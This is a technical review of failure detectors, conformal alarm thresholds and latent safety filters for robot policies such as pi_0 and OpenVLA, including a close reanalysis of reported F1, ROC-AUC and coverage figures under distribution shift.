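On the real robot with $\pi_0$, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41, while a detector that flagged every rollout would score 0.73. Flagging everything gives a high F1 when failures are common, and 0.73 implies that about 58% of the rollouts failed.

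The averaging also puts SAFE at a disadvantage in this comparison, because it includes strict settings, where a detector is supposed to flag few rollouts and so misses many failures. With its threshold low enough to flag everything, SAFE would also score 0.73. A fairer baseline is a detector that flags rollouts at random, from 10% of them at the strictest setting to 90% at the loosest. With 58% of rollouts failing, it would average about 0.50. SAFE scored below that too, so its alarms were of little use in these conditions.

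There is no score for the same probe under source conditions to compare with the 0.41, so it is unclear how much reliability SAFE lost. The probe may have been weak from the start, because it was trained on only 44 source rollouts (17 successes and 27 failures), far fewer than *SAFE* collected for its own hardware tests. In simulation, where the training set had about 450 source rollouts per policy, SAFE beat constant failure predictions with both policies, though only narrowly with OpenVLA.

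### Why the reported ROC-AUC is hard to compare

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC" of 0.26 for SAFE with $\pi_0$ on the real robot. They plot the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate at each of the nine settings, and take the area under only that stretch of the curve. A score of 0.26 therefore does not necessarily mean that the detector tended to score successes above failures, as it would with an ordinary AUROC. Always predicting failure scores 0.00 on this measure, because it produces a single point with no area under it, but would have an ordinary AUROC of 0.5.

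If the actual false-alarm rates ran from 10% to 90%, a detector with no ranking ability would score 0.40 and a perfect one 0.80. After a shift, the range of these rates may widen or narrow, which changes the score even if the ranking stays the same. So a score of 0.26 does not prove that the ranking was worse than chance, and it cannot be compared with the 0.64 that *SAFE* reports for new tasks on hardware.

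### Training and calibrating on varied scenes

Rajaprakash and colleagues produced the extra rollouts for SAFECAST by changing the scene or the instruction and running the policy again. They put a soft toy or a marker next to the target, changed the background, or reworded "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". Running the policy again matters because a changed scene can change the robot's movements and the outcome, so the old label might be wrong. In simulation, they excluded rollouts from the training data if the gripper followed nearly the same path as in a rollout they already had.

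They then added these rollouts to the probe's training data, its calibration data, or both. Extra training data can change how the probe ranks rollouts, because the probe learns a new score, while extra calibration data moves only the threshold. Comparing the two should therefore give some idea of what went wrong.

With $\pi_0$ on the real robot, training the probe on varied data raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.58, while calibrating it on varied data raised F1 only to 0.45. Rajaprakash and colleagues conclude that the probe had trouble separating failures from successes. They think $\pi_0$-FAST benefited more from varied calibration data, and suggest that misplaced thresholds may be the larger problem for stronger policies.

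The F1 scores do not support this second conclusion. With $\pi_0$-FAST, varied training raised F1 by 0.063 and varied calibration by only 0.006, so training helped more with both policies. But ROC-AUC for $\pi_0$ stayed at 0.26 after varied training and rose to 0.34 after varied calibration, while for $\pi_0$-FAST the two changes helped about equally. New calibration data does not change the probe's scores, so the rise to 0.34 must come from the thresholds, which means that this ROC-AUC does not measure ranking alone.

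Lost ranking seems the more likely problem with both policies, because moving the threshold alone improved F1 so little, but the evidence is thin. Even after the additions, the $\pi_0$ thresholds came from 23 successful rollouts, too few to place them precisely. The additions also increased the $\pi_0$ training set from 44 rollouts to 76, so some of the improvement may come from having more data of any kind. Measuring ordinary AUROC before and after the shift would have distinguished lost ranking from a misplaced threshold more cleanly.

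The remedy improved F1 in all four settings, and with $\pi_0$-FAST the detector then scored higher than always predicting failure. But with $\pi_0$ on the real robot, the best version reached only 0.58, not far above the 0.50 from random flagging.

Simulated data also modestly improved failure detection for $\pi_0$. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe entirely in simulation and set its thresholds with varied real rollouts. On the real robot, the probe reached an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a probe that used only real data. It is still a weak detector, but the approach could be useful where hardware time is scarce.

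In further simulations, Rajaprakash and colleagues added changes in lighting and table texture, instructions in the passive voice, and instructions such as "do not place it anywhere except on the plate". Training and calibrating on these more varied pools generally gave worse results than the original mix of extra objects and simple rewordings. An engineer therefore needs some idea of which changes the robot will meet. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may still degrade under changes outside the set they prepared.

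### Detectors that need no failures

Collecting failed rollouts can be expensive, and on some robots it is dangerous. Seligmann and colleagues designed a detector, VLA-FAIL, that uses no failure data. It raises an alarm when either of two scores exceeds its threshold.

The first score measures how far the policy's final-layer activations are from those it produces on its fine-tuning data. If $f$ is the current activation vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors from the fine-tuning data, the score is

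$$(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu).$$

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data varies little. VLA-FAIL computes it separately for each future action in the policy's plan and takes the largest value. In policies that start from random noise, the noise also affects the activations, so VLA-FAIL feeds in the same noise every time. Only a change in the robot's observations can then change the score.

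The second score measures whether the policy keeps changing its plan. Many VLAs plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again. VLA-FAIL compares the unused part of the old plan with the start of the new one. It averages the disagreement over time, because a single change of plan can be harmless.

Seligmann and colleagues tested both scores on LIBERO-Plus with two policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and the smaller X-VLA. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and equal to the share of failures for a random one. The combined detector averaged 0.94 with X-VLA and 0.72 with $\pi_{0.5}$, while distance alone averaged 0.87 and 0.64. Even a random detector gets a higher area when the policy fails more often, so the lower figures for $\pi_{0.5}$ do not show that its failures are harder to detect. The figures also come only from perturbed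 tasks, so they do not show how much worse either score performed than on unperturbed ones.

Plan consistency alone did slightly better than the combination in these simulations, with 0.96 and 0.75. On real robots, which method did better depended on the task. Distance reached 0.90 and consistency 0.83 with X-VLA on a task involving a drawer, but distance reached only 0.62 and consistency 0.99 with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a kitchen task. According to Seligmann and colleagues, consistency works well when a failing robot makes jerky movements, and distance works well when it repeats the same failed attempt or falls back on a default movement. Distance also tends to give earlier warnings.

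Both scores can miss a failure in which the activations look familiar and the plan stays the same. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. Some policies in LIBERO-Pro2.0 did ignore their instructions, so the gap is realistic.

Distance scores often separate success from failure poorly on new tasks, because a new task moves the activations away from familiar ones even when the robot is doing well. In tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the AUROC of a detector that learned what activations look like in successful rollouts fell from 0.90 to 0.63 on new tasks, while SAFE-MLP's fell by only 0.03.

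Storing failed rollouts for comparison does not reliably prevent this. On the real arm in *SAFE*, a Mahalanobis detector that used both successful and failed rollouts fell from 0.76 to 0.54. Park and colleagues found that the same kind of detector's balanced accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 with OpenVLA in simulation, but barely changed on their real cube tasks. VLA-FAIL is meant for policies fine-tuned on the tasks they will perform, so it should be used on entirely new tasks less often.

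A score based on actions may depend less on the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested the part of FIPER that measures how much a policy's actions vary when it generates them repeatedly for the same situation. Its AUROC was 0.79 with all tasks available beforehand and 0.84 on new ones. But the policy has to generate many actions at each step, which can be too slow for a large VLA on a real robot.

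### When the policy itself changes

Updating the policy, and not just changing its surroundings, can also disable a detector, because the detector's weights apply to particular positions in the activation vector. If a high value in the 200th position accompanied failures before the update, it may mean something else afterwards. For this reason, *SAFE* trained separate detectors for two versions of the $\pi_0$ reproduction that controlled different robots.

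Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST*, studied this problem with text classifiers rather than robots. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and used language models to turn each comment into an embedding, a vector of activations that represents the text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from these vectors. Then, to simulate an update to the language model, they added random noise to the vectors and left the classifier unchanged.

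The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. Someone monitoring only its confidence would have had little sign that the classifier no longer worked.

Noise can make a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector wrong but confident. The sign of the sum determines the answer and its size determines the confidence, so noise can flip the sign and still leave the sum far from zero. A robot's failure probe that ends in a similar calculation could fail in the same way.

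The noise turned each vector by about 30 degrees, not the roughly one degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the vector's 896 numbers, which gives the noise a typical length of $0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, while the original vector has length 1.

They also report a similar collapse after moving every vector by the same amount in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because with a linear classifier like theirs, the shift adds nearly the same number to every score. The ranking should therefore hardly change, and a new threshold should reverse most of the collapse.

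Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways, and that nobody knows how large the changes usually are. Their experiment shows that a classifier can fail while its confidence stays high, but not that an ordinary update would make it fail.

For robots, the nearest evidence is the near-chance ranking that Jadhav and colleagues found after a switch to another task or policy version, but their figure does not separate the effects of these two changes. A direct test would run the old and new policies on the same tasks and score both sets of rollouts with the old detector. The team would need new labelled rollouts for this, and could use some of them to retrain the detector if it failed.

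## Alarm thresholds and the guarantees attached to them

A running score needs a threshold before it can trigger an alarm. Many failure detectors, including SAFE and SAFECAST, set it using conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to keep one chosen error rate below a target. The method works for any detector, good or bad, and for any distribution of scores, but it assumes that new rollouts resemble the held-out ones. A new home, task or camera can break that assumption.

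### Setting a threshold from 99 rollouts

Suppose engineers have 99 successful rollouts that they did not use to train the detector, and they want false alarms in at most 10% of successful rollouts. A single high score at any step raises an alarm, so they take the highest score from each rollout and sort the 99 values. They set the threshold at the 90th smallest, and the robot raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds it.

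To see why this works, suppose we add one new successful rollout, which makes 100 highest scores. If the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that the new one could trade places with any old one without changing their joint distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order (leaving ties aside). It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 10% chance of happening. Independent rollouts under unchanged conditions are exchangeable, but the steps within one rollout are not, because each step depends on the one before. This is another reason to use a single value per rollout.

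With $n$ successful rollouts and a target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest value, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

If $k$ is larger than $n$, no finite threshold can give the guarantee. For a 10% target, this happens with fewer than nine successes. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated on only 12 to 14 successes in each real-robot run, so they could not guarantee targets below about 7%.

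The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025) points out that the false-alarm rate for any one calibration set follows a Beta distribution if the scores are independent and continuous. With 99 rollouts, that distribution has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibration sets would therefore give the robot a false-alarm rate above 10%, though usually not far above.

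### Why this does not limit missed failures

The calculation uses no failed rollouts, so it doesn't limit the miss rate. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the 10% false-alarm target but catch only about 10% of failures. An engineer told that a detector has "a conformal guarantee" needs to know which error rate the guarantee covers.

Feldman and colleagues calibrate on unsafe cases instead. People watch a robot's rollouts and stop any they consider unsafe, and the system stores the robot's state at each stop. During use, the robot raises an alarm when its current state is close enough to a stored one. The conformal threshold on this distance keeps the share of unsafe rollouts without an alarm below a chosen value. For a simulated quadcopter that had to fly through a gate, one person watched 200 flights and stopped 45. The average miss rate on other flights stayed below every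 target the researchers tried.

This guarantee has the opposite gap. It does not limit false alarms, so an alarm that is always on would satisfy it. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also measuring the distance to states from safe rollouts, but they cannot bound the false-alarm rate from unsafe cases alone.

### How much a shift can cost

If successful rollouts get higher scores in a new home, false alarms can go well above the 10% target, and the calibration data contain no sign of it. To bound such an increase, we need a measure of how different the old and new conditions are. Feldman and colleagues use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $F$ and $\tilde F$ give to the same event:

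$$d = \sup_A \bigl| F(A) - \tilde F(A) \bigr|.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common. Suppose half of a quadcopter's crashes involve the pillars on the left of a room and half involve those on the right. If the split changes to 70:30 and nothing else about the crashes changes, the distance is at most 0.2.

For a threshold calibrated on $N$ independent unsafe states with a target miss rate of $\epsilon$, Feldman and colleagues obtain

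$$\text{miss rate} \le \epsilon + \frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d - d^2).$$

With $N = 99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 0.2$, the second term is $0.99 \times 0.36 \approx 0.36$, so the 10% bound becomes about 46%. The same formula applies to false alarms when calibration uses successes, with $d$ measured between the old and new successful rollouts.

A tighter bound is available when the calibration data are independent of the new case, as they are in Feldman and colleagues' own theorem. The threshold is then fixed before the new case arrives. For any fixed threshold, the probability that the score is on the wrong side can change by at most $d$, by the definition of $d$. The bound is therefore $10\% + 20\% = 30\%$. The 46% comes from a more general argument that swaps the new case with an old one. This swap puts two cases in the wrong place, so the argument counts the shift nearly twice.

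*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, also has a bound that grows in proportion to the distance. In its tests, a model was calibrated on school mathematics problems and then given question sets increasingly unlike them. Coverage, the share of cases that meet the guarantee's condition, stayed above the theoretical minimum even on the most distant set. These bounds describe the worst shift of a given size, and an ordinary shift of that size may do much less harm.

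Feldman and colleagues show both outcomes in a simulated room with two groups of pillars. They used 25 crashes to calibrate for a 5% miss rate, then changed how often the quadcopter started on each side of the room. When the 25 crashes included both groups of pillars, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the new proportions were. When the crashes came from only one side, the miss rate rose steeply as flights moved to the other side, and in that case the theoretical bound was fairly close to the measured rate. In this test, having a few examples of each kind of failure mattered more than matching how often each kind would occur.

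In practice, nobody knows $d$ for a new home. If every image from the new home differs slightly from every calibration image, the distance between the two sets of images is 1, and the bound is useless even if the detector's scores have hardly changed. The bound also holds if $d$ is the distance between the score distributions, which is never larger. But estimating that distance requires scores from rollouts in the new home with known outcomes, and those rollouts could be used to set a new threshold directly.

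### A planner that asks for help

A threshold can also control when a robot asks a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots whose next step comes from a language model. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model is then asked which option is right, as a multiple-choice question, and KnowNo reads the probability that the model gives to each option's letter.

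These probabilities are often badly calibrated, so Ren and colleagues do not rely on them directly. They label the right answer in 400 example scenarios and record the probability the model gave it. Conformal prediction uses these values to set a cutoff that the right answer will exceed in a chosen share of new scenarios, such as 85%. The robot keeps every option above the cutoff. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

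An ordinary conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so Ren and colleagues make the cutoff slightly more cautious. The target then holds with 99% probability for the particular 400 examples collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest probability that the right answers receive anywhere in the sequence, so the bound covers the whole task.

In one hardware test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. The target was 75%, and the robot chose the right plan in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%. Without help it would have completed 38%, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, a mobile robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of step, so it can still hold when the robot fails to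 carry out the step, for example by dropping a bowl. Ren and colleagues name this as their method's main limitation, along with the assumption that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly.

After a shift, the method can fail without the robot asking for help any more often. If a new household's way of speaking makes the model confident in the wrong bowl, the right one falls below the cutoff and the robot proceeds with the only option left. The main experiments do not test this, because each calibration set comes from the same distribution of scenarios as the trials. Ren and colleagues also tried other language models, including GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters. The method still met its target because the robot asked for help more often. This shows that the method tolerates a poor model, but leaves open whether it tolerates a change after calibration.

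*CoFineLLM* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It uses fine-tuned language models as robot planners and draws its calibration and test missions from different distributions. Two differently fine-tuned models both kept their target coverage, though the test missions may have been no harder for them than the calibration missions.

Coverage can also fall when the tasks stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) changed only the settings used to run each language model. Eight small models averaged 90.2% coverage against a 90% target when calibration and testing used the same settings, but coverage fell when the settings differed. These tests did not involve robots, but KnowNo uses the same sort of probabilities, so a team that changes how it runs the planner's language model would need to calibrate again.

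### Bounding false alarms and misses together

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate their failure detector, VLA-TuG, on both successes and failures. They want a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below one target and the share of failures detected by the moment of failure above another.

Their procedure tests 181 candidate thresholds. For each one, it calculates how likely calibration results this good would be if the threshold violated one of the two targets, and it accepts the threshold only if that probability is very low. With at least 90% probability, every accepted threshold meets both targets on new rollouts that are exchangeable with the calibration set. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure returns none, and the engineers learn before deployment that the detector cannot provide the guarantee they asked for.

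The paper covers 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones but tests these bounds on only 218 of the simulated tasks. The real robot had too few successes to certify useful targets. In each of 14 runs, some tasks were held back, and the table shows how often each target held on those tasks. For VLA-TuG, the percentages are shares of certified runs. The last two columns give results for conformal thresholds calibrated on successes alone. The first threshold is constant, set as in the 99-rollout example, and the second varies over time, like the one SAFE uses.

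| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | False-alarm target held | Early-detection target held | Constant threshold: false-alarm target held | Time-varying threshold: false-alarm target held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 7% | 7% |
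| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Podolinsky and colleagues report in their abstract that the bounds on missed detections and false alarms stayed valid in up to 86% of runs, against at most 21% for the baselines. In the table, the 86% applies only to false alarms. The early-detection target held in 57% to 90% of certified runs. The researchers do not report how often both held in the same run, but that rate cannot have exceeded 75% at any setting, because it cannot be higher than the lower of the two separate rates.

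The 21% is also too low a ceiling for the baselines. It holds for the constant threshold at targets of 15% and above, but the time-varying threshold reached 29%. At the 10% target, the baselines reached 50% and 36%, while VLA-TuG certified no runs. Neither baseline bounds misses.

The comparison also favours VLA-TuG because its percentages leave out the runs in which no threshold qualified, which were probably among the harder ones, while the baselines had to produce a threshold for all 14 runs. The 86% is only six runs out of seven, and Podolinsky and colleagues describe these shares as trends.

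Much of VLA-TuG's remaining advantage seems to come from keeping false alarms well below the target. With a 20% target on familiar tasks, it gave false alarms in 10.4% of successful rollouts, compared with 19.2% for the constant threshold, so its rate had much more room to rise before exceeding the target. On new tasks, VLA-TuG with a 30% target had a false-alarm rate of 24.5% and detected 50.6% of failures early. The constant threshold with a 15% target had almost the same rates, 25.8% and 50.7%. An engineer could therefore get similar behaviour from the simpler method by setting its target to half the acceptable false-alarm rate. However, the simpler method gives no warning when a required detection rate is out of reach.

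On familiar tasks, VLA-TuG met both targets in every certified run, while the constant threshold met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs. Podolinsky and colleagues conclude that existing methods can give a false sense of safety. But the constant threshold's average false-alarm rate was never more than 0.1 percentage points above the target, and ordinary conformal prediction guarantees only an average rate. The danger is that users will mistake this for a guarantee about one robot.

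With both rates bounded, Bayes' rule also gives a minimum for precision. For targets of 20% false alarms and 35% early detection, Podolinsky and colleagues get a minimum of 71%, but that figure depends on the failure rate in their calibration data, which was about 58%. For a robot that fails one time in ten, the same targets guarantee a precision of only 16%.

### Allowing for a shift in advance

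Robust conformal prediction accounts for distribution shift by assuming a limit on its size and choosing a more cautious threshold from the start. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this method to robot planning, with a guarantee that holds for every distribution within a chosen distance $r$ of the training distribution.

If the total variation distance between old and new successes is at most 0.05, the false-alarm rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points. The engineers therefore calibrate for 5% instead of 10%, using the 95th smallest of the 99 rollout scores as the threshold instead of the 90th. The false-alarm rate then stays at or below 10% after any shift up to that size.

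For a shift of 0.2 this is impossible, because the engineers would have to calibrate for a false-alarm rate of minus 10%. Even at a shift of 0.1, they would have to calibrate for a rate of zero, and the only threshold that guarantees the target is one that no score can exceed. Other measures of distance can be less severe. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, presents runtime checks based on f-divergences, a family of measures that includes total variation distance. These checks also assume that the shift is no larger than a given value.

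Engineers have to estimate that value. If they guess too low, the guarantee fails without any sign, as it would have done before. If they guess too high, they get more protection against false alarms than they need, and a failure detector misses more real failures because its threshold is higher. *When Environments Shift* combines the method with a generative model that approximates the distribution for a given context. If the model is accurate, the safety margin has less mismatch to cover.

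### Correcting the threshold during use

The other main reply makes no assumption about the size of the shift and adjusts the threshold as errors occur. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this approach, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021, and some world-model filters now use it. It replaces the fixed target $\alpha$ with a working level $\alpha_t$, and after each case it applies the update

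$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the case was an error and 0 if not, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. When the bound is on false alarms, an error lowers $\alpha_t$, so the next threshold sits higher in the list of scores.

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use a close relative that moves the threshold $q_t$ directly:

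$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

With a 10% target and $\eta = 0.05$, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each successful rollout without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. Nine successes without an alarm offset one false alarm, so the threshold can settle only where about one successful rollout in ten triggers an alarm. This holds for any sequence of scores, however much the conditions change.

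The guarantee applies to the long-run average. If scores lie between 0 and $B$, Huang and colleagues prove that the error rate over any $W$ consecutive cases is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{B + \eta}{\eta W}.$$

For scores between 0 and 1 and the values above, the bound is $0.1 + 21/W$. This is 11% over 2,100 rollouts and 31% over 100. Over the first 20 it is 115%, which guarantees nothing because a rate cannot exceed 100%.

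The early period matters most when the errors are missed failures. One version of the rule lowers the threshold by 0.045 after each missed failure. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 when the robot arrives in a new home, and failures there score only 0.45. The robot has to fail six times without an alarm before the threshold is low enough to catch the seventh failure. If the failures are puddles on a power strip, a good average over the year does not make those early misses acceptable. Larger steps shorten this period, but they also make the threshold change sharply after a single error.

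The rule also requires feedback on when it was wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and give examples where such feedback comes naturally, such as a legged robot that predicts the shape of the ground and then walks over it. A failure detector that stops the robot rarely gets this feedback, because an interrupted rollout cannot show whether the alarm was false.

Huang and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated car on a busy motorway. A predictor estimated how close other cars would come, and the update rule tracked the size of its errors. When the combined value indicated danger, the car switched from a fast driving policy to a cautious one. Training covered speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second. Each drive lasted 40 seconds unless the car crashed.

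Extending the speed range to 50 metres per second shortened the fast policy's average drive from 33.6 to 13.3 seconds, but shortened the average drive with switching only from 38.7 to 34.9 seconds. The switching car averaged about 25 metres per second in the extended range, so it probably did well partly by staying at speeds the predictor was trained on. The theory similarly assumes that the robot has a cautious mode in which its errors become rare enough. A car can often slow down, but a robot arm holding a full watering can may have no equally safe alternative.

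Huang and colleagues also trained driving policies that received the adaptive error margin as an input and could learn for themselves when to drive cautiously. Outside the training range, these policies did worse than the simple switch. At 50 metres per second, the best of them averaged 20.1 seconds.

### Recalibrating without waiting for errors

A system might avoid having to learn from errors by using the new inputs alone. In weighted conformal prediction, calibration cases count for more if they resemble what the system now receives. This restores the guarantee if the correct answers for given inputs have not changed and the weights are accurate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried an approximate version on four classifiers that label text prompts as harmful or harmless. When a monitor detected that the scores had changed,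 the system reweighted its calibration data.

The four classifiers' prediction sets initially included the correct label for 88% to 91.5% of prompts, against a target of 90%. This share fell by 51.5 to 72.5 percentage points when the classifiers received paraphrased harmful prompts. Reweighting recovered 39 points for one classifier and at most 1.5 for each of the other three. Leong writes that the method "often fails in our tests".

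The weights came from a second classifier trained to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones by their embeddings. Because each embedding had thousands of numbers and there were only a few hundred prompts, the classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. Every calibration prompt then looked completely unlike the new ones and received the minimum weight. Because the weights were all equal, the threshold barely changed, even though the system appeared to adapt. On another set of prompts, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised coverage for the classifier Llama Guard from 55.5% to 88.5%.

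Reweighting rollouts by a robot policy's activations could easily have this problem. VLA-TuG takes 6,144 numbers as input at each step, more than any of Leong's classifiers does, and its calibration sets contain about 200 rollouts.

Part of the fall in Leong's tests occurred because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the later ones were all harmful. The threshold therefore limited errors only on harmless prompts, and coverage of harmful prompts was not guaranteed even before the wording changed. Similarly, a threshold set on a robot's successes does not limit how many failures it misses.

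## Filters that predict the outcome of an action

A latent safety filter scores the predicted outcome of a robot's next action before the robot carries it out, whereas most failure detectors score how the current rollout is going. The prediction comes from a world model, a network that learns from recordings how a robot's observations change after each action. Such a filter can stop a robot arm before it pulls over a tower of blocks. But the recordings may not cover the situation the robot is in, which can make the predictions wrong.

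### From a camera image to a decision

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a filter that works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a latent state $z$, a list of about 1,500 numbers in their robot-arm tests.
2. The robot's policy proposes an action $a$, and the world model predicts the latent state $z'$ that would follow.
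3. A safety value function $V$ scores $z'$. The score is positive if the robot could still avoid failure from there, and negative if it could not.
4. If $V(z')$ is above a small margin, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise control passes to a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest predicted safety value.

The safety value builds on a simpler component, a failure classifier $\ell$. The classifier is trained on recordings in which moments of failure, such as a block falling, are labeled. It learns to give these moments negative scores and all others positive ones. Because it scores each moment separately, it detects many hazards too late to avoid them. For example, a car that has not yet hit a wall may already be too close to turn away.

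The safety value therefore has to include the future. It does this through a version of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it:

$$V(z) = \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\bigr\}.$$

Suppose a robot carries a watering can past a power strip, and the classifier would score the next four moments 0.8, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.6. The third score is negative because the can drips on the strip. We calculate the values backwards from the last moment, where the value is 0.6. At the third moment it is the smaller of −0.4 and 0.6, which is −0.4, and it stays at −0.4 for the two earlier moments. Because of the minimum, a later recovery can't cancel a failure. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards. The four scores add up to 1.3, so the total would be positive despite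 the spill.

The maximum is over the actions the robot could take, so the safety value is the lowest score along the best available route. If a different action at the second moment took the robot around the strip, and no later score fell below 0.2, the value at the first two moments would be 0.2.

In practice Seo and colleagues use a discounted version,

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\bigr\},$$

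with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that repeated updates settle on a single solution. They raise $\gamma$ to 0.9999 during training, where the extra term hardly matters.

The value function and the fallback policy both come from reinforcement learning inside the world model. In the robot-arm tests, each practice run starts from a recorded state and continues for up to 30 predicted steps, so no real blocks fall. However, a wrong prediction can do harm both in training, by distorting the safety value, and in use, when the filter evaluates an action. Cao and Bansal (2026) give the same warning about training in *When World Models Lie*, and their filter adjusts how conservative it is according to the prediction errors the robot observes.

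Developers also decide before training what counts as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues describe a robot that sweeps clutter from a table and has to keep objects out of one area. If the user later wants the objects collected there, a fixed filter would block the right action even if every prediction were correct. With AnySafe, the user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid and can change it without retraining the filter.

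### A car that jumps out of danger

Seo and colleagues show the basic fault with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but no training recording shows the car entering the rectangle. When they give the world model actions that would steer the car into the rectangle, it predicts that the car jumps to a safe place. That place has a high safety value, so the filter allows the actions.

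A check for strange-looking predictions could easily miss this jump, because a car in open space looks ordinary. Detecting the jump requires looking at the state and action that led to it. In a related test, the recordings contained 1,000 safe drives and none that entered the hazardous area. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states. When the check also used the action, it recognised 87%.

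### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, recognised 95% of the unsafe states in that test and correctly passed 93% of the safe ones. It adds a group of small networks, five in the robot-arm tests, that each predict the next latent state as a bell curve with a centre and a width. The uncertainty score $u$ measures how much the networks disagree:

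$$u = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k).$$

Here $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, and $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If all five networks predict the same wide curve, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. The outcome is then random, but the networks had enough training examples to agree on how random. If they predict narrow curves in five different places, $u$ is large, which indicates epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of training data.

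A prediction counts as unfamiliar when $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, which conformal calibration sets from held-out recordings. UNISafe then replaces the classifier's score with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\bigr\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. An unfamiliar prediction gets a negative score, just as a fallen block does. Because this score goes into the Bellman equation, the filter also learns to avoid states from which the robot could not help ending up somewhere unfamiliar, and the fallback policy learns to steer back towards familiar ones. A plain novelty alarm would go off only once the robot was already there. In an extended version, the robot halts and waits for a person if even the fallback action is too uncertain.

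The benefit shrinks as the recordings cover the hazard better. In another car test, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 careful drives with different numbers of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. With no random drives, the balanced accuracy of the safety value was 0.50 for the plain filter, which is chance, and 0.84 for UNISafe. With 50 random drives, the figures were 0.84 and 0.93, and with 500, both filters reached 0.97.

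### Block plucking and Jenga

In a simulated block-plucking task, a robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 recorded attempts and tested each filter from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
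| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

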